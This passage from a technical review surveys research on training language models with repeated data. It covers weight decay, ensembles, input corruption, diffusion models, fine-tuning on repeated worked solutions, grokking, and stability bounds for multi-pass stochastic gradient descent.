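| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion, 2 epochs: 18.2 | 2.5 billion, 4 epochs: 16.6 |

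The two settings do about equally well near the break-even points, but the gap between them widens quickly beyond those points. With 250 million tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ operations lowered the perplexity of the strongly regularised model from 21.66 to 20.34, but did not help the weakly regularised one.

In a wider sweep that also included 0.5 and 3.0, stronger decay always reduced P and raised the single-epoch loss. The best strength is therefore higher with more compute or less text, which fits the very high values that Kim and colleagues found for large models on 200 million tokens.

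How much tuning weight decay matters also depends on batch size. In Min's runs on a billion tokens, tuning mattered a good deal with batches of 512 sequences. With batches of 64, the value that was best after one epoch, 0.3, stayed best until the loss levelled off. Small batches add noise, but they also take more steps per epoch. Because the optimiser applies decay at every step, the same decay value can shrink the weights more over a run.

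### Decay on the embedding table

A language model's output matrix turns the model's final numbers into a score for each possible next token. Some models also use this matrix as their embedding table, which is called weight tying. Four of the nine open-source training programs that Min surveyed apply no weight decay to the embedding table by default.

Min tested both choices on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, repacking documents into new sequences each epoch. The table gives the best held-out loss and the epoch when it occurred.

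| Embedding table and output matrix | Decay on the embedding table | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | no | 2.971 (24) | 3.064 (24) |
| Tied | no | 2.971 (24) | 3.061 (20) |
| Separate | yes | 2.951 (32) | 3.050 (28) |
| Tied | yes | 2.946 (32) | 3.030 (28) |

Tying the two matrices had almost no effect on its own. Weight decay on the embedding table helped at both batch sizes, and it helped most when the matrices were tied. The tied model has about 1.3 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, so extra capacity can't explain its lower loss.

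These are small gains next to the 0.147 nats that Min got by reducing the batch from 512 to 64. But together with repacking, they raised the best epoch count for smaller models, from 32 to 80 at 474 million parameters and from 112 to 240 at 153 million.

### Averaging several models trained on the same text

Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement from ensembles. They trained K models on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the random starting weights and data order. They then combined the models' predictions by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one.

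This averaging never gives a higher loss than the members' average loss, and it gives a lower one wherever they disagree. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, and the first is correct. One model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The geometric means are 0.6, 0.17 and 0.17, which add up to about 0.95, so rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the correct token a probability of 0.63. Averaging removes some of the probability on the wrong tokens because the two models divide it differently.

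For an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models combined in an ensemble, the estimated loss was 3.34, below the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43. So when text is scarce and the total parameter count is large enough, several medium-sized models do better than one big one.

The best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay made each member overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that more overfitted members may learn more varied features of the text. If both the number and the size of the members grow without limit, the estimate falls to 3.17, which the baseline could match only with 5.17 times as much text. That estimate is extrapolated from limits that were themselves extrapolated,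 so it is much less certain than the measured result, in which an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as the baseline would with 3.75 times as much text.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, because every member has to run for every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation through distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from the output of a trained one, the teacher. Eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32 as an ensemble, generated text without a prompt. A student of the same size as each of them then trained on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size.

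Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a student of the same size with a loss of about 3.43. This is surprising, since the generated text can't contain more information about language than the teacher had. One proposed explanation is that a student with new starting weights combines what it learns itself with what the teacher learned, much like an ensemble.

### Changing the text between passes

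Cropping and flipping give an image classifier a slightly different picture on each pass. Language models can get similar variation if the training program corrupts the input text but keeps the original next token as the target.

Xu and colleagues tested this on models that already had strong weight decay. Their method, masked-input regularisation, makes a copy of each sequence x in which a random share of the tokens is blanked out. It then adds the loss on the corrupted copy x̃ to the ordinary loss, with a weight μ:

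$$\text{loss} = L(x) + \mu\,L(\tilde{x})$$

Every step then needs two runs through the model, so the method needs less text but more compute. With 100 million unique tokens, it lowered the held-out loss at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with all five random seeds. The reduction grew from 0.006 nats for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the two largest, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The method also helped at all five sizes on code, although the researchers had tuned the settings only on web text.

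They estimate that this helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text, for collections of 200 to 400 million tokens. The estimate compares fitted limits for infinitely large models, so it probably overstates the benefit for small ones. Much of the gain came from predicting ordinary words or punctuation marks after unusual text, such as rare names, mixed alphabets and broken words. A model that relies less on the exact wording of its context should predict these tokens better.

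Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of alterations in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, or half a token per parameter. For each method, the table shows how the task changes, using the example sentence "The ship left the harbour at dawn", and gives the lowest held-out loss in nats and the epoch at which it occurred.

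| Method | What the model sees | What it must predict | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | The ship left the | harbour | 4.015 (16) |
| Masking, 15% of tokens | The (blank) left the | harbour | 3.910 (28) |
| Random replacement, 15% of tokens | The copper left the | harbour | 3.841 (28) |
| Right to left, half of sequences | dawn at | harbour | 3.910 (32) |
| Fill in the middle, half of sequences | The ship / at dawn | left the harbour | 3.947 (16) |
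| Mostly the next token, sometimes up to five ahead | The ship left | harbour | 3.870 (60) |
| 5% replacement, right to left and looking ahead | all three changes | | 3.805 (68) |

Random replacement probably works better than masking because a wrong word is harder to detect than a blank, so the model has to infer from context which words are correct. Filling in the middle lowered the minimum loss slightly, but the loss then rose steeply and was higher than the unaltered run's by epoch 40.

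Regularisation methods that work well alone can interfere with each other. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead while replacing 15% of the tokens gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than training with no alteration, because predicting ahead depends on the nearby words and the replacements had damaged them. Combining the same two methods with reversed sequences, and replacing only 5% of the tokens, gave the best result of all.

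Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual strength, so part of the 0.21-nat gain from their best combination might disappear in a strongly regularised model. Xu and colleagues started from strong decay and saw a much smaller gain, which also suggests this.

### Corruption has an immediate cost and a delayed benefit

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, explain why the benefit depends on when training stops. If the program sometimes swaps a token for a random one, the model can't fully trust the token c that it sees. For a simple source in which each token depends only on the one before, the best prediction is a blend:

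$$Q_c = \alpha_c P_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,\pi$$

Here P_c is the true distribution of the next token after c, π is the average distribution over the whole collection, and α_c is the probability that c is genuine. With 15% replacement, α_c is about 0.85 when the random tokens are as common as the real ones. A next token that is 99% certain then gets a probability of about 84%. Where the next token depends little on c, P_c is close to π and blending barely changes it. This distortion is present from the first step, but the benefit appears only once the model starts to overfit.

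Shin and Kim's runs on real text support this account. They trained a 336-million-parameter model for about 22 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text. Replacement removed a little over a third of the rise in loss after the minimum, but it lowered the minimum by only 0.06 nats for Korean and 0.09 for Japanese. With the learning rate scheduled for two epochs, replacement raised the loss by 0.06 nats in both languages. With it scheduled for eight epochs, replacement lowered the loss by 0.17 nats for Korean and 0.10 for Japanese.

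At the end of the long runs, replacement gave a lower loss on nine of ten collections, which included code, chess games and speech transcripts. The exception was a set of census records in a rigid, highly repetitive format. On an artificial source, models trained with replacement reproduced a larger share of their training passages word for word than models trained without it. Replacement can therefore limit the damage to held-out loss without stopping a model from memorising its training text.

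Splitting words into tokens differently in each epoch also varies repeated text without changing the words. "Harbour" might be one token in one epoch and "har" plus "bour" in the next. Chai and Xiong tried this with 45-million-parameter models and compared their loss with that of ordinary runs of the same length.

| Epochs | Change in loss from re-tokenising (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
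| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Up to four epochs, re-tokenising the text with varied splits made the task harder and brought no benefit. At sixteen epochs, it removed most of the damage from repetition, but the loss was still 0.064 higher than in an ordinary four-epoch run. Going from four epochs to sixteen raised the loss by 0.218 without re-tokenising and by 0.054 with it. These models were trained without weight decay, which might have removed some of the same damage.

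### Are diffusion language models better at reusing text?

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a passage of L tokens uses the same L beginnings as context. A masked diffusion language model instead trains by hiding a random share of the tokens, from a few to all of them, and predicting the hidden ones from the visible text on both sides. Each pass can hide different tokens, and there are 2^L possible ways to hide them, so repeated passes are much less alike than they are for an ordinary model.

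Ni, Liu and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) that this makes diffusion models much better at learning from scarce text. They trained a diffusion model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with 41% and 29% for an ordinary model. Guessing gives 25% on both. The diffusion model's scores were still rising when training ended.

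In another experiment, Ni and colleagues fixed the total at 96 billion tokens and varied how many were unique. Diffusion models did better than ordinary ones when there was little unique text, but worse when there was plenty. A diffusion model with half a billion unique tokens roughly matched an ordinary one with 1.5 billion. Masking some of the ordinary model's input, or randomly switching off some of its neurons (dropout), improved it, but it still did worse than the diffusion model. However, they estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an ordinary one to reach its best performance.

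Xu and colleagues object that the ordinary models in such comparisons had too little regularisation, since the diffusion studies used a weight decay of 0.1 for both ordinary and diffusion models. They trained both kinds on 100 million tokens, with weak and with strong weight decay. These are the held-out losses for models with 257 million parameters.

| Model | Weight decay 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
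|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With weak weight decay, the advantage of diffusion was reproduced. Strong weight decay helped both models, but it helped the ordinary model far more, and the advantage disappeared. Results were similar for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters.

The diffusion losses are upper bounds, because the training objective is at least as large as the true loss. The diffusion model's true loss could be below 3.48, and perhaps below the ordinary model's 3.42, so we can't conclude from the table that the ordinary model is better. Xu and colleagues took the diffusion model's best loss at any epoch but the ordinary model's loss at the end of training, which favours diffusion. They also gave the diffusion model a weight decay tuned for ordinary models, which favours the ordinary model.

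Their objection is convincing for held-out loss. It doesn't show whether regularisation would close the 15-point gap on HellaSwag, because they didn't compare the two kinds of model on tasks and they used a tenth as much text. A fair test would be to train a strongly regularised ordinary model on the same billion tokens and score both models on the same benchmarks.

Diffusion models do overfit eventually. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to 21,345 training runs. Under this law, loss falls and then rises with more epochs, and the epoch at which it starts to rise is proportional to U^0.39 / N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. For a model with ten billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the law gives about 1,100 epochs. Chai and Xiong's rule for ordinary models without weight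 decay, 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51, would give about 47. Both numbers are extreme extrapolations, but the gap is so large that diffusion models probably tolerate more passes than ordinary models without weight decay.

As with ordinary models, weight decay made little difference to diffusion models in a single epoch but helped in long runs on repeated text.

### Which gains reach real tasks

The best evidence that these gains carry over to tasks comes from experiments with weight decay and ensembles. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by held-out loss alone, then tested the finished models on PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy, which cover everyday physical reasoning and school science. Their best ensemble beat the best unregularised model by 9% on average, and their best distilled model beat the unregularised model of the same size by about 7%.

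Lovelace and colleagues found a similar pattern on 19 language tasks. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, strong decay lowered the average loss from 1.52 to 1.36 bits per byte. Near the break-even point, at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, it made no real difference (1.46 against 1.47). Min's combination of repacking, tying and embedding decay lowered the loss on HellaSwag at all three model sizes.

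The evidence is weaker for corrupted text. Masked-input regularisation improved six of eight scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. Guessing gives 50%, so the baseline was below chance, and most of this gain is weak evidence of better comprehension. The other changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

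Chen and colleagues' altered runs averaged 41.2% to 43.3% on five tests, compared with 41.0% for the unaltered run. Guessing would average 40%, so the models were too weak for the tests to be informative. Neither Shin and Kim nor Chai and Xiong tested their models on tasks.

Held-out loss can also exaggerate how much repetition harms performance on tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* tracks an ordinary one-billion-parameter model over 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After the held-out loss began to rise, the model gave lower probabilities to both right and wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, but those of wrong answers fell faster, so the model kept getting better at telling them apart. A developer who stops training at the lowest held-out loss may therefore stop too early for some uses.

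Kim and colleagues also tested reuse by continuing the training of Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens from a mathematics collection of 73 billion. They compared the results with a run on all 73 billion tokens that used the settings of an earlier study. They scored each run by its average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3% |
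| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, repeated | 35.8% |
| Two models trained this way, averaged | 38.8% |
| Four models, averaged | 40.4% |
| Eight models, averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

Only the ensembles of four and eight models beat the run on the full collection. Repetition alone added 1.3 points, much less than smaller batches or averaging, and stronger weight decay did not help, perhaps because the model had already learned from a huge amount of other text. The comparison also favours the small collection, because Kim and colleagues used smaller batches, which added 3.9 points, for the run on 4 billion tokens but not for the run on 73 billion.

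## Can repeated examples be better than new ones?

In the pretraining experiments, a repeated token helped at most about as much as a new one from the same source. Yet several studies report that repetition beats new data at equal compute. In some, the new data were of lower quality or on another subject, so the advantage came from a better choice of text. In a few, the new examples came from the same source as the repeated ones, and repetition itself seems to have helped.

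### Good text ten times or ordinary text once

Developers filter web text before training on it, and a strict filter leaves much less. DCLM-baseline, for example, contains only the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier ranks highest. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models either for ten epochs on DCLM-baseline text or for one epoch on ten times as much RefinedWeb text. The total number of tokens was the same, but the ten-epoch models had a higher average score on 22 language tasks, at compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude.

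The result depended on stronger weight decay. The table gives average scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, counting repeats.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay (0.0316) | Twice the usual | Three times the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten epochs did 6.1 points worse than a single pass over new text of equal quality. Doubling the weight decay recovered 3.4 of those points. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay with roughly the square root of the number of epochs. For ten epochs, that is about 3.2 times the usual value, but twice the usual value worked better here, so the rule is only a starting point.

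The best score, 55.0, came from using DCLM-baseline text once. Repeating filtered text beat using new text from RefinedWeb because the new text was of lower quality. C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-baseline all lost value at a similar rate when repeated, despite their differences in quality. When there were too few unique tokens for the size of the model, repeating the filtered text many times could do worse than one pass over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect that a developer with far more compute than data would do better to repeat RefinedWeb a couple of times.

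They also trained models with seven billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, varying the number of copies of individual documents. When they chose from 3.8 trillion tokens, training on one copy of each of the best documents gave a score of 46.1, and training on up to four copies of the very best gave 46.0. When they chose from only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, using up to five copies of the best documents gave 41.2, against 40.4 for using every chosen document about three times. The differences are small, but they suggest that extra copies of good documents help only when good documents are scarce.

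### More mathematics in place of general text

A developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics may have little mathematical text but plenty of general web text. Each extra pass over the mathematics then takes the place of new web pages. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* found that new text from a field was better than repeats. It also reports runs that repeated a fixed amount of specialised text one to seven times and filled the rest of training with new web text. Loss on held-out text from the field was lowest at five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text.

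The best number of passes hardly changed when the unique specialised text made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the run, and it rose slightly with model size. Keeping the learning rate high for longer also allowed more passes. Text could be repeated more in fields where the model reached a lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and passes across four fields. Chai and Xiong, by contrast, found that code could be repeated less than web text. They trained on one source at a time, whereas the runs above always included new web text. The new text may limit overfitting on the repeated part.

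Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, repeated a much smaller collection many more times. They continued pretraining existing models on five billion tokens, including 100 million unique tokens of mathematics used between one and thirty times. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose with the number of passes and was much higher after thirty than after one. But mathematics made up 2% of the run at one pass and 60% at thirty. The experiment therefore shows that more mathematics is better than more general text for learning mathematics, but it can't show that repeated mathematics is better than new mathematics.

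When the researchers continued training to 180 epochs, accuracy peaked at about 50 epochs and then fell sharply as the held-out loss began to rise. Fifty epochs would already use up the five-billion-token budget, so the later results must come from runs with more compute. Loss fell quickly and stayed near zero for the half of the held-out tokens that the starting model predicted most confidently, but it fell at first and then rose for the quarter that the model predicted least confidently. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar eventual rise in loss in fine-tuning.

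### A few hundred worked solutions, repeated 128 times

In fine-tuning, repeated examples have worked better than new ones from the same source. Developers teach language models to reason by training them on long worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on random selections of 200 to 51,200 solutions from one collection, covering mathematics, code and general conversation. They used one solution per step, so training on 400 solutions for 128 epochs took 51,200 steps, the same as training on 51,200 solutions for one epoch.

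They tested the models on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For Olmo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, training for 128 epochs on 400 solutions gave accuracy 12 to 26 percentage points higher than training for one epoch on 51,200, depending on the test. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and its third column shows how often Olmo3-7B's most likely next token matched the training text.

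| Epochs | Solutions | Training tokens matched | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The comparison was careful. The smaller selections were subsets of the larger ones, and every run started from the same model and had its own complete learning-rate schedule. The researchers also tuned the learning rate on the one-epoch run, which should have favoured new data.

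Accuracy stopped improving around when a model had memorised its training solutions, and further epochs made both Qwen models worse. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore recommend adding epochs until the model correctly predicts nearly all its training tokens. Held-out loss would be a poor guide to when to stop, because it rose substantially while accuracy improved. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, repeating 200 solutions lowered scores less than training once on larger sets for the same number of steps.

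Whether the solutions were correct mattered surprisingly little. In one experiment, Olmo3-7B trained for 16 epochs on 400 solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. It scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 29.3% on GPQA, against 37.3% and 23.4% after training on solutions with correct answers. On AIME 2025, the model trained on correct solutions scored about a point higher. Wrong answers may come from harder problems that are more useful for training, but the result also suggests that the model learned the form of a long solution more than its content.

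Part of that form is ending the response. A model that reaches the 30,000-token limit before finishing gives no answer and scores zero. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and 89% after 32. For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues also report accuracy among the finished attempts alone.

| Epochs | Solutions | Attempts finished | Correct, of all attempts | Correct, of finished attempts |
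|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

If the one-epoch model had finished as often as the 16-epoch model and kept its usual accuracy on finished answers, it would have scored about 42%, slightly more than the 16-epoch model. On this test, repetition may therefore have mainly taught the model to finish within the limit. But the one-epoch model may have finished only the easier questions, in which case the flat last column hides a real improvement in reasoning. Requiring every model to answer when it reaches the limit would help distinguish these explanations.

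Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition draws out abilities that the model gained in pretraining, but they don't have a tested explanation. They call the link between memorisation and better generalisation an open problem.

New problems did better than repeated ones in a test on artificial arithmetic. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, fine-tuned two models of three billion parameters on chains of 8 to 24 operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. They used either 384,000 problems once each or 6,000 problems 64 times each. The written solutions varied in detail. For a chain that starts at 2, adds 5 and multiplies by 3, a full solution gives 2 + 5 = 7 and then 7 × 3 = 21. A composed solution gives (2 + 5) × 3 = 21, and an implicit one gives only 7 × 3 = 21, without showing where the 7 came from.

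Using new problems instead of repeated ones helped more with both shortened forms than with full solutions. Making 64 passes over the 6,000 problems instead of one improved the models trained on composed solutions and harmed those trained on implicit ones. The harmed models still did well on chains of the lengths they had trained on, but got worse as the chains grew longer. A developer with few examples should therefore check what the solutions leave out before repeating them many times.

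### One problem and a million attempts

Reinforcement learning offers a more extreme case. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same accuracy.

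This result only matches training on new problems, and only the question repeats. At each step the model makes 1,024 attempts at the problem and trains on them. The attempts keep changing, so the training text is largely new. The model could already do most of the problem before training. In one run, accuracy on the single problem reached its ceiling within 100 steps, but the average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

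Much of the gain does not depend on learning from the problem's answer. When the researchers removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages more varied output, accuracy on MATH500 still rose to 63.4%. They also found that part of the improvement came from writing answers in the expected format, whether training used one problem or the whole set. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where one problem raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.8% and the full set raised it to 43.2%.

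Later work suggests that training on one problem can be enough to bring out what a model already knows, but the evidence that it teaches new mathematics is weak. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on one example worked only when the task already suited the model, and that training on one kind of logic puzzle did not help with others. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a study of reinforcement learning in which accuracy rose far more when the scoring accepted only the trained answer format than when it accepted others. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen models improved even when the reward was unrelated to correctness, while Llama and OLMo models barely changed. It attributes this to the Qwen models having already memorised some of the test answers. That study did not train on just one example, but memorisation could also explain any large gain by a Qwen model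 on these tests.

### Generalising long after memorising

In grokking, a network answers its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for a long time and then learns to answer those too. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the division table modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely moved until 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. The training half has 4,656 examples, so with batches of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 epochs.

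Stopping at the first sign of overfitting would have missed the improvement. But this is a data-matched result, and a compute-matched comparison is impossible because the whole table would run out after 18 steps. The closest substitute is to give the network more of the table, which always helped. In a similar task, when the network had between 25% and 30% of the entries, each one-point reduction raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. Repetition made up for the missing examples, but going from 30% to 25% took five to eight times as many steps.

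Repeating data does not always cause a long delay. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples that Power and colleagues' networks needed to generalise. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only within a limited range of sizes. A network whose weights start too large can therefore fit its examples quickly but take a long time to reach that range. Using this account, they produced grokking on images and text and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Weight decay made no clear difference in the single-problem reinforcement learning runs, so Wang, Yang and colleagues regard the late gains in those runs as a different phenomenon.

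### Arithmetic that new examples fail to teach

The strongest evidence that repetition itself can help comes from tasks in which a program can generate unlimited new examples. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, and only the number of different examples varied.

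| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Models reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models with unlimited examples always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Another 19 trained on two billion examples did no better, whereas five of 19 models limited to 100 million different examples learned the task with the same amount of training. Models limited to ten million or fewer overfitted.

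Results were similar on two other tasks. When the task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a model trained on about a billion examples recognised 62 of the divisors from 1 to 100 if it reused a set of 25 million, and 27 if every example was new. When the task was to find the eigenvalues of 10-by-10 matrices, no four-layer model learned from new examples, but four of the 30 that reused examples reached 99% accuracy.

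Repeating only a small part of the data also worked. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the examples for the divisor task from a fixed set of 50,000, using each about 3,000 times, and generated the rest during training. The models recognised 67 divisors on average, against 25 without the fixed set. By contrast, language models that took a tenth of their text from a small pool did worse. The difference may arise because answers in the divisor task are exact, so repeating an example does not repeat noise.

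Better data probably does not explain the result, because the repeated examples were chosen at random. Choosing them by difficulty or by the size of the answer brought little or no gain, and replacing the set after every 10 to 100 uses made no difference. But the models learned only when batches mixed repeated and new examples.

Unlike grokking, these gains came without a long delay, from millions of examples and with several different optimisers. But they were unreliable, because only about a quarter of the models fully learned multiplication even with the best number of examples. On that task, accuracy rose in sudden jumps between long flat stretches. Repeated examples may help a network to leave a flat stretch by pushing the weights in a consistent direction, but Charton and Kempe did not test this. They expect the effect to carry over to fine-tuning language models, but did not try it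 there.

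## What has been proved about second and later passes?

Charton and Kempe found that repeated examples helped transformers learn arithmetic, but they did not prove why. Mathematicians have proved results about reuse only for much simpler models, with effects ranging from serious harm to large gains.

### The guarantee for one pass

The classical guarantee covers convex losses whose slope never exceeds a fixed limit, with the best weights within a fixed distance of the start. Excess loss is the population loss minus the lowest population loss achievable in the allowed region. One pass over n examples, with a step size proportional to 1/√n, gives an expected excess loss of order 1/√n, so halving this bound takes four times as many examples. Nemirovsky and Yudin proved in 1983 that no method can improve on this rate for every such problem, as Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) recount in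 *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*.

The proof is short. Choose units in which the slope limit and the starting distance to w* are both 1, and write F for the population loss. On average, each step changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2 \le \mathbb{E}\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[F(w_t)-F(w^*)] + \eta^2$$

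The middle term is progress towards w*, and the last is the price of following a noisy gradient. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below zero, so adding up n steps gives

$$\text{average excess loss} \le \frac{1}{2\eta n} + \frac{\eta}{2}$$

With η = 1/√n, the right-hand side is 1/√n. Because the loss is convex, the average of the weights over the run satisfies the same bound.

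The middle term contains the population loss only because new examples give unbiased estimates of its gradient. From the second pass on, the argument works only for the training loss, so theorists need a different one for the population loss.

### How far one example can move the result

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds the generalisation gap by how much the trained model depends on any single example. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expected gap between training and population loss is then also at most ε, because a training example and a fresh one come from the same source and differ only in that the model trained on one of them, and stability limits how much that can change the loss.

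To find ε for SGD, run it on two datasets that differ in one example, using the same order for both. Most steps use an example that the datasets share. If the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, and the steps are not too large, such a step never pushes the two sets of weights further apart. The step that uses the differing example can push them apart by up to 2η. It comes up once per pass, so after T steps, or k = T/n passes,

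$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2\eta T}{n} = 2\eta k$$

The bound grows with the number of steps because each pass uses the differing example again, which can move the two runs further apart, and a merely convex loss need not bring them back together. For 10,000 examples and the usual one-pass step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten.

This bound is an upper limit on the gap, so its growth doesn't prove that extra passes do harm. Dividing the step size by the number of passes also keeps the bound at 2/√n for any number of passes, and the weights still move far enough to fit the training data about as well as in a single pass. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this to SGD with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. The excess loss is of order √(F(w*)/n) after any number of passes, provided the step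 size is reduced in proportion as the number of steps grows. This is better than 1/√n when F(w*), the loss of the best possible model, is small.

Under the stronger assumption that the loss curves upward by at least γ in every direction, each shared step pulls the two runs closer together. Hardt and colleagues get a bound of 2/(γn), which does not grow with the length of training. Adding weight decay to a convex loss gives it this curvature.

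For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, their bound requires step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t at step t. Constants aside, it is

$$\varepsilon \lesssim \frac{T^{\,\beta c/(\beta c+1)}}{n}$$

where β limits how fast the gradient can change. If βc is 1, ten passes over 10,000 examples give about 0.03. The proof uses the fact that a run typically takes many steps before it reaches the differing example, and by then the steps are small. Developers rarely shrink the step size this quickly, so the bound says little about ordinary training of large networks.

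### When one extra pass ruins the result

The argument for convex losses fails if the loss has kinks, where the slope jumps. Suppose the loss is |w| and the step size is 0.1, with one run at w = 0.01 and the other at w = −0.01. Both use the same example, but the slopes are 1 and −1, so the runs move to −0.09 and 0.09. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18.

Bassily and colleagues proved that kinks in the loss function add a term of order η√T to the stability bound. With the one-pass step size of 1/√n, this term is already about 1 after a single pass, so the bound guarantees nothing. The older argument still shows that a single pass works, but it doesn't cover a second.

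*Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, by Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, settles what can happen next. From the end of the second pass up to n passes, the worst-case excess loss is of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt{T}$$

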